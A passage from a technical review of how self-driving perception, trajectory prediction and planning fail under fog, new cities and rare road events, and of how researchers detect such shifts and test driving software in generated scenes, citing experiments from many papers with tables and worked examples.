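|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and lidar | 76.8% | 76.1% | 65.5% |
| Cameras, lidar and radar | 77.8% | 77.3% | 66.3% |

The version with radar scored about one point of mAP higher, and the gain was smallest in the densest fog. The radar may not account for all of the gain, because this version started from the trained camera and lidar network and received further training. However, the radar covered only the area in front of the car, which contained 43% of the vehicles, and the simulator omitted the strength of radar echoes, which many detectors rely on. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a good radar could contribute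 in real fog.

Lidar worked well at short range. For vehicles within 40 metres, a lidar-only detector trained on a mixture of fog densities had an mAP of 93% in the lightest fog and 78% in the densest. In the densest fog, the lidar returned almost nothing from beyond 36 metres. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from about 37 miles per hour. Lidar could therefore support driving in dense fog at city speeds, but not at motorway speeds.

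Slowing down is the simplest fallback, and *Hidden Hazards* gives some evidence on whether it works. When the patch covered the hazard, Qwen-Drive planned to travel 1.1 metres less over five seconds, and its collision rate did not rise significantly. AutoVLA planned to travel 0.6 metres more, and its collision rate rose by 4.8 points. But Qwen-Drive did not slow down in artificial fog, and its collision rate there rose by 8.7 points in the main test, although fog had no such effect on the 599 other scenes. In real night scenes, it slowed down slightly when the patch covered the hazard, but its collision rate still rose by 9.0 points. A small reduction in speed may therefore not be enough. A Waymo car also slowed down but still drove into flood water.

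Handing over to a driver takes longer. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins to stop by itself. At 60 miles per hour the car covers 268 metres in that time, more than five times the visibility in the densest *FogDrive* setting. A monitor that averages its score over ten seconds to avoid false alarms would double the distance. Tesla's alerts left far less time, and some came immediately before the crash.

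The car therefore has to slow down as soon as it detects the fog, without waiting for the driver. With the same reaction time and braking as before, it can stop within 50 metres from about 45 miles per hour.

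## Experiments on unfamiliar road behaviour

When road users behave in unfamiliar ways, such as during a police traffic break, the camera image can look entirely normal, so repairing it cannot help. The networks that forecast other road users' paths and plan the car's own must handle the unfamiliar behaviour.

### Forecasting and imitating motion

A trajectory predictor receives a road user's positions over the last few seconds, the surrounding traffic and a map of the lanes. It returns several candidate paths, usually with probabilities. Researchers compare these paths with the one the road user took. The final displacement error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions at the end of the forecast. Most benchmarks count only the closest candidate, so a predictor can score well even if its other candidates are implausible.

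Imitation planners work similarly, but they predict what an expert driver would do in the car's place. The car then follows the predicted path.

Errors in trajectory prediction are hard to notice. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, point out that forecasts can still look plausible on the map when their accuracy collapses, and that the predictor's own uncertainty estimate may not rise.

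Results also depend on whether the test is open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, a planner receives recorded frames, and its plan has no effect on the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, usually in a simulator, and the planner receives the resulting frames. Suppose a planner steers one degree off course at 15 metres per second, which would move the car 26 centimetres sideways every second. In an open-loop test, the drift never builds up because every new frame starts from the human driver's position. In a closed-loop test, the car is 1.3 metres off course after five seconds unless the planner corrects it. Recordings of good drivers contain few examples of such positions.

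### Bent roads and new cities

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, tested three predictors trained on Argoverse, a dataset from Pittsburgh and Miami. They left the road near the car unchanged and bent the part further ahead into a single turn, a double turn or a series of ripples. If the car's past speed was too high for the bend, they lowered it to at most

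v = √(μ · g · R)

where μ is the friction coefficient (0.7), g is gravity and R is the radius of the sharpest curve. For a radius of 20 metres, the limit is 11.7 metres per second, or 26 mph.

The predicted paths left the road in 1% to 2% of scenes on the original roads and in 63% to 82% on the bent roads. A simple rule-based model that follows the centre of the lane never left the road, so the bends were drivable. Bahari and colleagues suggest that in most training scenes the future path can be predicted from the past one, which lets a predictor rely little on the map.

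These percentages are not failure rates for real bends, because the method searched for the worst bend for each scene. Bahari and colleagues also looked for similar roads on maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico. They found that LaneGCN, one of the predictors, failed on some of these roads and succeeded on others, but they do not give a failure rate.

LaneGCN did much better in a test with real roads. *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization* (Ye, Zhou and Wang, 2023) sorted Argoverse scenes into ten groups by road shape, trained on seven and tested on the other three. LaneGCN's final error was only 5% higher on the unfamiliar shapes than on the familiar ones, while a newer predictor, HiVT, had a final error 15% higher. Ye and colleagues then described each position by its distance along the lane and its offset from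 the lane's centre. In these coordinates, a car that keeps to its lane moves in a straight line even when the road curves. HiVT's final error on unfamiliar shapes fell from 1.38 to 1.26 metres, and the gap between unfamiliar and familiar shapes shrank to 2%. This method needs no generated data, but it works only when the map is right and the vehicle roughly follows a lane.

Moving to another dataset does more damage. Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, converted three datasets to a common format and trained the same predictors on each. Their score is the final error of the closest of six candidates after six seconds, in metres, plus (1 − p)², where p is the probability the predictor gave that candidate. Lower is better. The table shows the scores of a predictor called MTR:

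| Training data | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Datasets differ in how they were recorded and labelled as well as in how people drive. To control for this, Feng and colleagues also compared cities within a single dataset, nuPlan, using 10,000 samples from each. A predictor trained in Singapore, where people drive on the left, scored 2.1 there and 4.9 in Pittsburgh. But a predictor trained in Boston, where people drive on the right as they do in Pittsburgh, also went from 2.2 in Boston to 4.1 in Pittsburgh.

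In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) used recordings from the cars of the Russian company Yandex. They trained predictors on dry-weather drives in Moscow and tested them on drives in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, including some in rain and snow. For one ensemble of five networks, the error in final position of the closest predicted path rose 39%, from 1.64 to 2.28 metres. City and weather changed together, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

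### Planning for the worst model

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) tested detection and recovery together. Its method, robust imitative planning (RIP), is based on generative models, each of which learns the distribution q(y | x) of the paths y that an expert driver takes in a scene x. The model treats a path as a sequence of positions and gives each position a bell curve that depends on the scene and the earlier positions. The density of the whole path is the product of the densities of its positions.

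RIP trains several such models on different random samples of the same expert drives. In familiar scenes they should agree. In an unfamiliar scene the training data no longer determine their answers, so they may disagree. The cautious version of RIP picks the plan whose worst score is best:

y* = argmax over y of min over k of log q_k(y | x)

When the car has a destination, the score also includes a term that rewards plans ending near it. The other main version replaces the minimum with the average over the models.

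Suppose a car trained in a town without roundabouts approaches one. Three models score two plans, with invented numbers:

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight on | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4.0 | −10 |
| Slow down and follow the curve | −5 | −5 | −6 | −5.3 | −6 |

Averaging selects the plan that drives straight across the central island. The worst-case rule selects the curved plan because model 3 gives the straight plan a density about 8,000 times lower than the other two models do.

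RIP detects unfamiliar scenes by computing the variance of the scores for the plan it has chosen. In this example, the variance is 18 for the straight plan and 0.2 for the curve. The averaging version would therefore raise an alarm because it chooses the straight plan, while the worst-case version might not because it chooses the more cautious curve, even though the scene is equally new to both. Missing the alarm is harmless if the curve is safe.

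The rule works only if at least one model detects the danger. All three models learn from the same drives, so they could all give the straight plan a score of −1, and then neither the rule nor the variance would help. If only model 3 is wrong, the car slows down for no reason.

### Results on nuScenes and CARNOVEL

On real nuScenes recordings, RIP's plans were closer to the human driver's path than those of DIM, an earlier method that uses a single model of the same kind. The table shows the final error of a single plan, in metres:

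| Method | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| DIM, one model | 8.22 | 8.91 |
| Ensemble, best case | 7.92 | 8.39 |
| Ensemble, average | 7.62 | 8.19 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 7.45 | 8.09 |

The best-case version scores each plan using whichever model rates it highest. It also beat DIM, so part of RIP's advantage comes from using several models rather than from caution. The test is open-loop. Filos and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no control over the split between training and test scenes, so the test may not involve any distribution shift.

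They therefore built CARNOVEL, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. All planners learned from the simulator's automatic driver in one town, then drove routes with features that the town lacks. The table shows the share of trips completed without an accident or a traffic violation:

| Scenes | Best other method | DIM | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 66% | 74% | 69% | 84% | 87% |
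| Busy town | 65% | 47% | 51% | 65% | 63% |
| Hills | 60% | 70% | 75% | 98% | 88% |
| Roundabouts | 20% | 20% | 6% | 38% | 42% |

Caution clearly helped in these experiments. The best-case ensemble did worse than the single model on abnormal turns and roundabouts, so having several models is not enough. But the results do not show whether the worst case is a better rule than the average, because each did better in two kinds of scene and the differences are within the margin of error. In the busy town, RIP did only as well as a method that reads the true positions of all objects from the simulator.

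Even the best version of RIP failed on 58% of roundabout trips. DIM and another earlier method had completed almost 100% of the usual CARLA benchmark, where the test town resembles the training town, but in roundabouts they completed only 20% and 8% of trips. A high closed-loop score is therefore evidence of robustness only if the test contains something new. CARNOVEL is also limited, because three of its four kinds of scene change the road rather than the behaviour of other drivers.

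To test detection, Filos and colleagues collected 50 crashes for each method and examined the method's uncertainty four seconds before impact. They found that disagreement between RIP's models was a useful warning, but DIM's own density was not. Four seconds is enough time to brake, but how useful the alarm is also depends on how often it goes off during normal driving.

### Asking an expert for help

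Since RIP sometimes detected that a scene was unfamiliar but still failed to drive through it, Filos and colleagues added a variant called AdaRIP. When the variance for the chosen plan exceeds a threshold, an expert takes over the driving, and the car records what the expert does and updates its models with the example. Filos and colleagues set the threshold on separate data so that no more than a chosen share of dangerous cases goes undetected.

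In the CARNOVEL scenes where RIP had done worst, AdaRIP's success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. The demonstrations came from the simulator's automatic driver, which responds at once, whereas a human may need ten seconds to take over. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP needs many examples and tends to forget what it learned earlier, so a car that has learned to use roundabouts might get worse at ordinary junctions.

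Tests on recordings of real traffic support the idea that training on examples from the new setting helps. According to *STEP* (2025), predictors trained only on Argoverse 2 did much worse on rounD, a dataset of roundabouts. After further training on a small part of rounD, they could match a predictor trained on rounD from scratch. A developer can do this further training and test the result before the cars enter a new area, which is safer than updating the models during a drive.

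### Detecting unfamiliar motion

RIP's uncertainty was much less useful for recognising a new city. When Malinin and colleagues applied RIP to the Yandex recordings, its uncertainty separated Moscow from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor with an AUROC of 51% to 53%, hardly better than chance.

The same uncertainty did help to find inaccurate forecasts. Malinin and colleagues replaced the forecasts with the true paths one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the remaining error over the whole process. This average was 0.26 metres for the best ensemble, compared with about 0.54 metres if the order had been random. A monitor based on this uncertainty can therefore warn of a difficult moment without detecting that the car has left the conditions it was trained for, probably because many forecasts are uncertain in every city, for example when a driver at a junction has not indicated a turn.

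*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) reports an AUROC of 71% on the same dataset. Its monitor splits the observed path in two and forecasts the second half from the first. Because the second half has already happened, the monitor can check the forecast immediately. The prediction error alone gives an AUROC of 51%, close to chance, so the monitor instead uses the error's gradient, which measures how much the error would change if the network's internal features changed slightly.

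A simplified case suggests why this could work. If a network predicts a position as a bell curve with standard deviation σ and misses by r, its loss is r²/2σ² + log σ, leaving out a constant, and the gradient with respect to the predicted position has size r/σ²:

| Forecast | σ | Miss r | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2 m | 2 m | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Confident | 0.5 m | 1 m | 1.3 | 4.0 |

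The losses are almost equal, but the gradient is eight times as large for the forecast that was confident and wrong.

De Vita and colleagues also removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from Argoverse's training data and tried to detect them as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 70% to 79%, but the unfamiliar paths often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of the Yandex result. They suspect that training did not converge properly after they removed so much data. A monitor with this problem is of little use in a car, because nobody knows in advance whether a high or a low score indicates danger.

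In a simple closed-loop motorway simulator, the gradient one second before a collision separated crashes from safe driving with an AUROC of 96% at intersections, compared with 64% for an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The comparison did not include a simple check of distance and closing speed, which might also predict many crashes one second ahead. One second of warning also leaves little time to brake. A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared slows by only 2.5 metres per second before impact.

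A monitor can also wait to see whether the forecasts come true. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted a classical method called CUSUM, which adds up evidence over time. In its simplest form, the running total is

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + e_t − c)

where e_t is the latest forecast error and c is an allowance for normal errors. With c = 1.5 metres and errors of 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3 metres, W is 0, 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5. An alarm threshold of 4 ignores a single bad forecast but reacts to three in a row.

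Guo and Su observed that errors on real drives switch between low and high levels, and their 2025 method adapts the threshold to the current level. Their 2026 method has mathematical guarantees on delay and false alarms and does not need a detailed description of unfamiliar behaviour. In tests on recorded drives, both methods reduced the delay before an alarm. But like averaging over frames, they are better suited to a lasting change, such as a new city, than to a single driver suddenly cutting in.

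### Training on generated traffic

Training on more real data improves ordinary forecasts much more than the hardest ones. When Feng and colleagues trained MTR on all three datasets instead of nuScenes alone, its score on moderately difficult nuScenes paths improved from 4.52 to 2.97. On the most difficult paths, which deviate furthest from a simple extrapolation of past motion, it improved only from 4.25 to 4.20. The combined data contain about two million paths, but few are this difficult. Researchers have therefore tried to generate rare behaviour.

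Bahari and colleagues trained LaneGCN further on a mix of original scenes and scenes with bent roads. The share of bent scenes in which its predictions left the road fell from 66% to 46%, and its accuracy on the original scenes did not change. With the mildest bends, the share fell only from 8% to 7%. The training and test bends came from the same three formulas, so the gain may not carry over to real roads of other shapes. Bahari and colleagues chose formulas over a learned generative model because, they argued, a learned model cannot generate scenes beyond what its training data contain.

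*Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) selects rare scenes from the training data and uses a diffusion model to generate new continuations of them. The generated paths have to be varied and typical of the rare cases. They also have to be realistic, because a predictor trained on impossible traffic can learn irrelevant patterns. *A Trajectory Generator for High-Density Traffic and Diverse Agent-Interaction Scenarios* (2025) instead places dense traffic on real maps and adds lane changes, overtaking and sharp turns. It reports that predictors trained with this traffic became more robust, especially in crowded scenes.

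Both experiments measure forecast accuracy, so they do not establish that a car would drive more safely in a closed loop. More accurate forecasts help only if the planner uses them well. In Waymo's flood and school-bus recalls, the cars had recognised the situation but still responded wrongly.

Generators face the same data shortage as the predictors. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) notes that models trained on real drives often struggle to produce risky traffic because normal events vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Developers can steer a generator towards a near-collision because they can describe one as a short distance between two cars. A police traffic break is harder to request from a model trained without examples of one. A developer who can describe the break precisely could also write it as a rule.

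### Recorded rare events

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's end-to-end dataset of rare events from real drives. The dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. In one sample of 6.4 million miles, an automatic search selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total. The search criteria include road closures, uniformed people directing traffic, flooded roads and cyclists losing control, so the dataset covers unfamiliar behaviour more directly than a change of city does.

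A planner's distance from the human driver's path is a poor measure in such scenes, because there may be several good responses. Waymo therefore had people rate three possible paths per scene from 0 to 10. A plan receives a path's rating if it stays within set limits of that path. At higher speeds, the limits are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. Outside these limits the score falls quickly. If a path is rated 10 and a plan is 1.2 metres to the side of it after three seconds, the plan scores 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3 for that moment. If it is within the limits after five seconds, it scores 10 there, and the average is 8.2.

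No plan can score below 4, however dangerous it is. A planner that scores 9 in 77% of scenes and 4 in the rest averages 7.85, about the same as leading systems. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists one method at 7.856 and another at 7.84 among the ten best published. Xu and colleagues report 7.986 for Poutine, a planner based on a language model. Poutine was trained with the benchmark's own score as the reward, so part of its lead may come from fitting the scoring rule.

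Training on these rare events helped only slightly. On a separate set of similar scenes, the score of Waymo's simple baseline rose from 7.14 to 7.22 after training on the dataset's 2,037 training segments. Using all the cameras raised the score to 7.30, and sampling several plans per scene raised it to 7.39.

Even collections of rare events consist mostly of milder examples. *nuReasoning* (2026) contains 20,000 clips that people confirmed as unusual, and a large share of them show work zones. On its ten-point difficulty scale, 81.3% of the clips score 5 or 6, and only 0.4%, or about 80 clips, score 9 or 10.

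The Waymo benchmark is also open-loop. It can show whether a planner's first response to a cone or a police officer resembles a good driver's, but not whether the planner would recover from a poor response. A closed-loop test needs traffic that reacts to the car. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses a diffusion model to simulate such traffic in tests based on nuPlan, making other cars cut in aggressively and brake suddenly. The planners it tested failed in ways that the standard nuPlan tests had not revealed.

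## Testing driving systems on generated scenes

Besides simulating traffic, a generative model can produce camera and lidar data while the driving software runs, which lets developers look for failures before they happen on a road. Testing requires more accurate generated images than training does, because a single bad test image can cause a failure that would never occur in reality or hide one that would, while one bad image among thousands does little harm in training.

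### How a driving world model runs a test

*Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes how a driving world model responds to the car's actions. The model uses diffusion to generate video in short chunks, each based on the frames generated so far and the controls for the next moment. In a closed-loop test, the driving software receives each finished chunk and chooses its next action, which the model uses to generate the following chunk. Since every chunk builds on earlier ones, an error can persist or grow.

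In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model based on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo lists three ways to control it:

- **Driving actions.** Engineers can take a recorded drive and change what the car did, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.
- **Scene layout.** They can change the road, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users.
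- **Text.** They can request a different time of day or different weather, or describe an entirely new scene.

The model produces camera images and lidar points. It can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the data that Waymo's sensors would have recorded. The demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant and a car driving out of a fire. Waymo describes the output as highly realistic, but the announcement contains no benchmark results, and the company does not seem to have published any since. It is therefore unknown how often Waymo's software fails in generated scenes, or how many of those failures would also occur on a road.

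Google DeepMind released Genie 4 in October 2026. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and visual details can still drift over time. In a driving test, a parked van that changes shape could make the software brake unnecessarily.

One of Waymo's demonstrations shows furniture floating in a flooded cul-de-sac. The flood incident that led to a recall came two months after the announcement. Waymo has not said which floods, if any, it used to test the software, so the incident does not show that the world model failed as a test tool. A test in a cul-de-sac might also have missed the defect, which affected faster roads.

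### Restyling a simulator's images

In a fully generated test, the generative model also has to predict how the car moves and what happens in a collision. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, leave the physics to a conventional simulator instead. A diffusion model only redraws each camera image, for example as a desert or a dust storm. The driving network steers using the redrawn image, and the simulator moves the car. The road keeps its shape, so the correct steering stays the same. Baresi and colleagues excluded changes that could alter the correct steering, such as a switch from sunshine to snow, which would reduce the tyres' grip.

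The study compared three ways of redrawing an image. Instruction-editing follows a text command and can alter any part of the picture. Inpainting keeps the road pixels and repaints everything else. Inpainting with refinement does the same, then lightly redraws the whole image so that the old and new parts fit together.

They tested four lane-keeping networks in nine conditions, which they grouped by how poorly an autoencoder trained on familiar images reconstructed them. A failure means that the car left its lane or hit something. Adding up the published counts gives these totals:

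| Method | Familiar conditions | Intermediate | Unfamiliar | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

The three methods produced 600 failures in 108 runs, compared with 31 in the simulator's built-in weather and lighting conditions. Baresi and colleagues do not state how many runs produced the 31, so the failure rates may differ by less than the totals do. More than two thirds of the 600 came from instruction-editing, whose images people rated the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may have misled the networks. The other two methods produced 189 failures, still six times as many as the built-in conditions.

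To prevent false failures, an automatic filter outlines the road in the original and the redrawn image and rejects the new image if the outlines differ too much. It rejected about 48% of the instruction-edited images, less than 1% of the inpainted ones and 12% of the refined ones. Baresi and colleagues checked the filter by asking people whether the road was the same in 108 pairs of images. People reached a clear verdict on 87 pairs:

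| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Filter rejected | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report an error of 3%, the share of all 87 pairs that the filter wrongly accepted. But 6% of the accepted images, the ones that reach the driving network, showed a different road. The filter also checks only the road's shape, so an image can pass even if no real street could look like it.

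The diffusion models took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, which lengthened a test run from 16 minutes to between 53 and 77. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained a small GAN for each condition to imitate the diffusion model. Each GAN takes 12 milliseconds per image and adds 2% to the length of a run, although training these GANs took more than 150 hours of graphics-card time.

A second experiment tested InterFuser, a system that uses three cameras and lidar, on city streets in the CARLA simulator. It ran no red lights and hit no vehicles with the original images, but ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles with the redrawn ones. Some of the red-light failures could be false, because the filter compares the outlines of traffic lights and would probably miss a red light that the GAN had turned green.

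### Judging realism

According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a simulator can create false confidence by being easier than reality and hiding failures, or false alarms by causing failures that would not happen on a road. Realistic images might reduce both problems.

Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, measured realism with three AI models as judges. They took 40 clear-weather images from ACDC and used four generative editors and two libraries of simple filters to add fog, rain, snow or darkness. A judge accepted an image if the new condition looked real and the rest of the scene had not changed. The table shows the share of images accepted, averaged over the four conditions:

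| Editing method | All three judges | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.8% | 85.0% | 99.7% |
| Gemini | 90.2% | 74.4% | 98.1% |
| OpenAI | 85.8% | 62.5% | 97.5% |
| Flux | 62.6% | 38.1% | 74.8% |
| imgaug (filters) | 26.3% | 1.3% | 38.9% |
| albumentations (filters) | 24.2% | 1.3% | 35.6% |

The best generator's acceptance rate was 3.6 times that of the better filter library. The filters did best in fog, where the judges accepted over 60% of their images, and worst in snow and at night. All three judges ranked the top four methods in the same order, but differed in how highly they rated the images. Gemini accepted the smallest share of edited images, yet it accepted 99.4% of real bad-weather photographs, more than either other judge. It may have detected traces of editing that the others missed.

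The kind of error matters more for testing than the acceptance rate. For Qwen and OpenAI, 67% and 74% of rejections cited only a change in the content of the scene, while 97.5% of those for imgaug cited only an unrealistic appearance. A generator may paint convincing snow but remove a pedestrian, whom a filter would leave in place under unconvincing snow. If the test still uses the original labels, it then counts the driving system as failing to detect someone who is no longer in the picture.

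Ruck and colleagues did not compare the AI judges' assessments with people's or run a perception network on the images. Their results therefore show which images other AI models classed as realistic, but not which ones predict real failures.

### Generated night compared with real night

*Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing prediction. It addresses the problem that a test set may contain too few images of a condition for its effect to show in the score. The system uses a vision-language model to label the conditions in each image and finds those that are rare but strongly affect a network's features. A diffusion-based generator then converts images of common conditions into images of the rare ones.

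In their driving experiment, the test set had 1,000 day images and 100 night images from BDD100K. They trained one Faster R-CNN detector on 5,000 day images, and another on these and 5,000 night images. The table shows mAP50, including the scores on images from a generator that had learned night from wildlife cameras:

| Detector trained on | Real day | Generated night | Night from the wildlife generator | Real night |
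|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 52.6% | 37.2% | 36.6% | 35.4% |
| Day and night | 51.7% | 41.1% | 40.9% | 41.1% |

Tests on the generated images predicted a loss of 15.4 points for the day-trained detector, and the real loss was 17.2. For the other detector, the prediction was exact. The generated images also led to the right choice between the two. On the original test set, the day-trained detector scored higher, at 46.7% to the other's 46.2%. Adding generated night images reversed the order, to 40.3% and 41.7%, and so did adding real ones, to 42.7% and 44.3%.

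These results are encouraging for generated tests, but the wildlife generator casts doubt on the explanation. Wildlife cameras record most night scenes in grey infrared, so the generator's images look quite unlike a street at night. Yet its scores are almost as close to the real ones, and slightly closer for the day-trained detector. The agreement may therefore come partly from a general loss of detail that happens to lower the score by about the right amount. Hashemi and colleagues suspect that their generator's limited resolution blurs small objects. If so, a detector could miss distant cars in the generated images because they are blurred and in the real ones because they are dark. Testing this would require comparing which objects the detector misses, not only how many.

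The generator also needed real night images from BDD100K for training. Those images need no bounding boxes, so a developer can use the generator to save labelling, but not to test a condition that nobody has photographed. General image editors could in principle produce images of such a condition from a text prompt. Hashemi and colleagues found hand-written prompts unreliable for producing test images, even though Ruck's judges accepted nearly all of Qwen's edits. An image that looks real may therefore still be unsuitable for a test.

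Rain and snow were harder to generate. The generator often just darkened the sky, without adding the wet roads and umbrellas that come with real rain. For these conditions, Hashemi and colleagues compared image features but did not test a detector.

### The generator has a training distribution too

As with generated traffic, the main objection is that the generator learns from data and may fail on the same rare scenes as the driving software. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that generative world models often degrade sharply when conditions differ from those in their training data. Developers also have to think of a hazard, such as a fallen power line, before they can request it in a text prompt. The prompt can make the hazard appear more often, but it does not give the model more examples of how a cable hangs or how drivers react to it.

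*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in the car's own actions. A world model learns how the view changes after the actions that human drivers usually take. Suppose the software under test swerves hard at high speed, which hardly any driver in the training data did. The model may generate a smooth lane change like those in its training data, and the test then records a safe manoeuvre instead of a crash.

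They tested two open driving world models, Vista and Epona, on 400 clips from nuScenes. Each model received one of eight commanded manoeuvres, and a separate network estimated the path shown in the resulting video:

| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video (FVD, lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Correct manoeuvre (chance is 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average error of the path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
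| Time until the average error exceeds 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produces better video but follows commands less well. The 1.8-metre limit is half the width of an American lane. Braking to a stop from 60 miles per hour at 5 metres per second squared takes 5.4 seconds, longer than either model stays within that limit. Waymo's model is newer and may do much better, but there are no comparable figures for it.

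Waymo answers the objection about rare scenes by pointing to Genie 3's training data. Most driving simulators of this kind learn only from the developer's own road recordings, whereas Genie 3 first learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, which probably includes many floods and elephants that no robotaxi has met. This is a good argument for the appearance of rare things but a weaker one for lidar, because ordinary videos contain no laser measurements and Waymo had to teach the model lidar in a later stage of training. Calm water can reflect a laser pulse away from the car, so a flooded road may return few points. A model that learned lidar mainly on dry roads might generate a solid surface there.

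A scene converted from a dashcam video of a real flood involves less guesswork because its camera view comes from an actual event. Other simulators reconstruct a recorded drive in 3D, and developers can check the result against the recording. But Waymo notes that these reconstructions break down when the car takes a very different route, which is when developers most need them for testing.

Oefinger and colleagues propose that a world model should have a stated range of conditions and be blocked from simulating anything outside it. This requires a detector of unfamiliar inputs, with all the weaknesses of such detectors. Enforcing the limit strictly would also exclude many of the rare scenes that developers want a world model for.

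### Matching generated failures with real ones

The decisive test is to run the same driving software in generated scenes and in real scenes of the same kind, and compare the failure rates. It would be best to match the scenes one by one. Suppose a developer stages 100 lane closures on a test track, generates a version of each, and gets these invented results:

| | Fails in the real scene | Passes in the real scene |
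|---|---|---|
| Fails in the generated scene | 12 | 8 |
| Passes in the generated scene | 3 | 77 |

The car fails in 20 of 100 generated scenes and in 15 of the 100 corresponding real ones. The two tests agree in 89 cases, but 8 of the 20 generated failures are false alarms, and the generated scenes miss 3 of the 15 real failures. Agreement alone is a poor measure when failures are rare, because a simulator in which the car never failed would still match the real results in 85 cases.

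*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports a small test of this type for scenes inside a car. Researchers rebuilt 53 computer-rendered scenes with real objects, such as a phone or a baby seat, and found 89% agreement between the rendered and real versions. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes more than 10,000 simulated road scenarios and a limited set of drives with a real vehicle. In the real drives, perception degraded roughly as predicted in simulation. Oefinger and colleagues also cite WorldGym, where robot control programs that did well in generated video tended to do well in reality.

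Comparisons of simulated and real driving tests seldom measure whether the system drives safely. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between the two. Of these, 132 compared simulation directly with reality, but many compared sensor data or vehicle motion. Only 26 of the 235 reported collision rates, and eight reported how often the system passed a test or a driver had to take over. Among the studies that tried to narrow the gap, 41 used generated content.

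How much of this evidence a developer needs depends on the purpose of the test. An engineer looking for bugs can examine each generated failure and discard the false ones, so even a flawed generator can be useful. A developer needs more evidence to justify releasing the software based on a low failure rate, because nobody examines the failures that the generator missed.

Waymo's recalls could supply some of the real cases. The company could run the software version that drove into the flood, or past the cones, in generated scenes of the same kind and count how often it failed. It would also need scenes that the software handled correctly, and a generator that wasn't trained on any of the real recordings. With 100 independent scenes and a true failure rate of 15%, the measured rate would have a standard error of 3.6 points, which is small enough to expose a badly misleading generator. A developer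 can stage 100 lane closures or shallow floods, but it can't stage tornadoes, so it would have to assume that a generator that is accurate for cones and water is also accurate for tornadoes.
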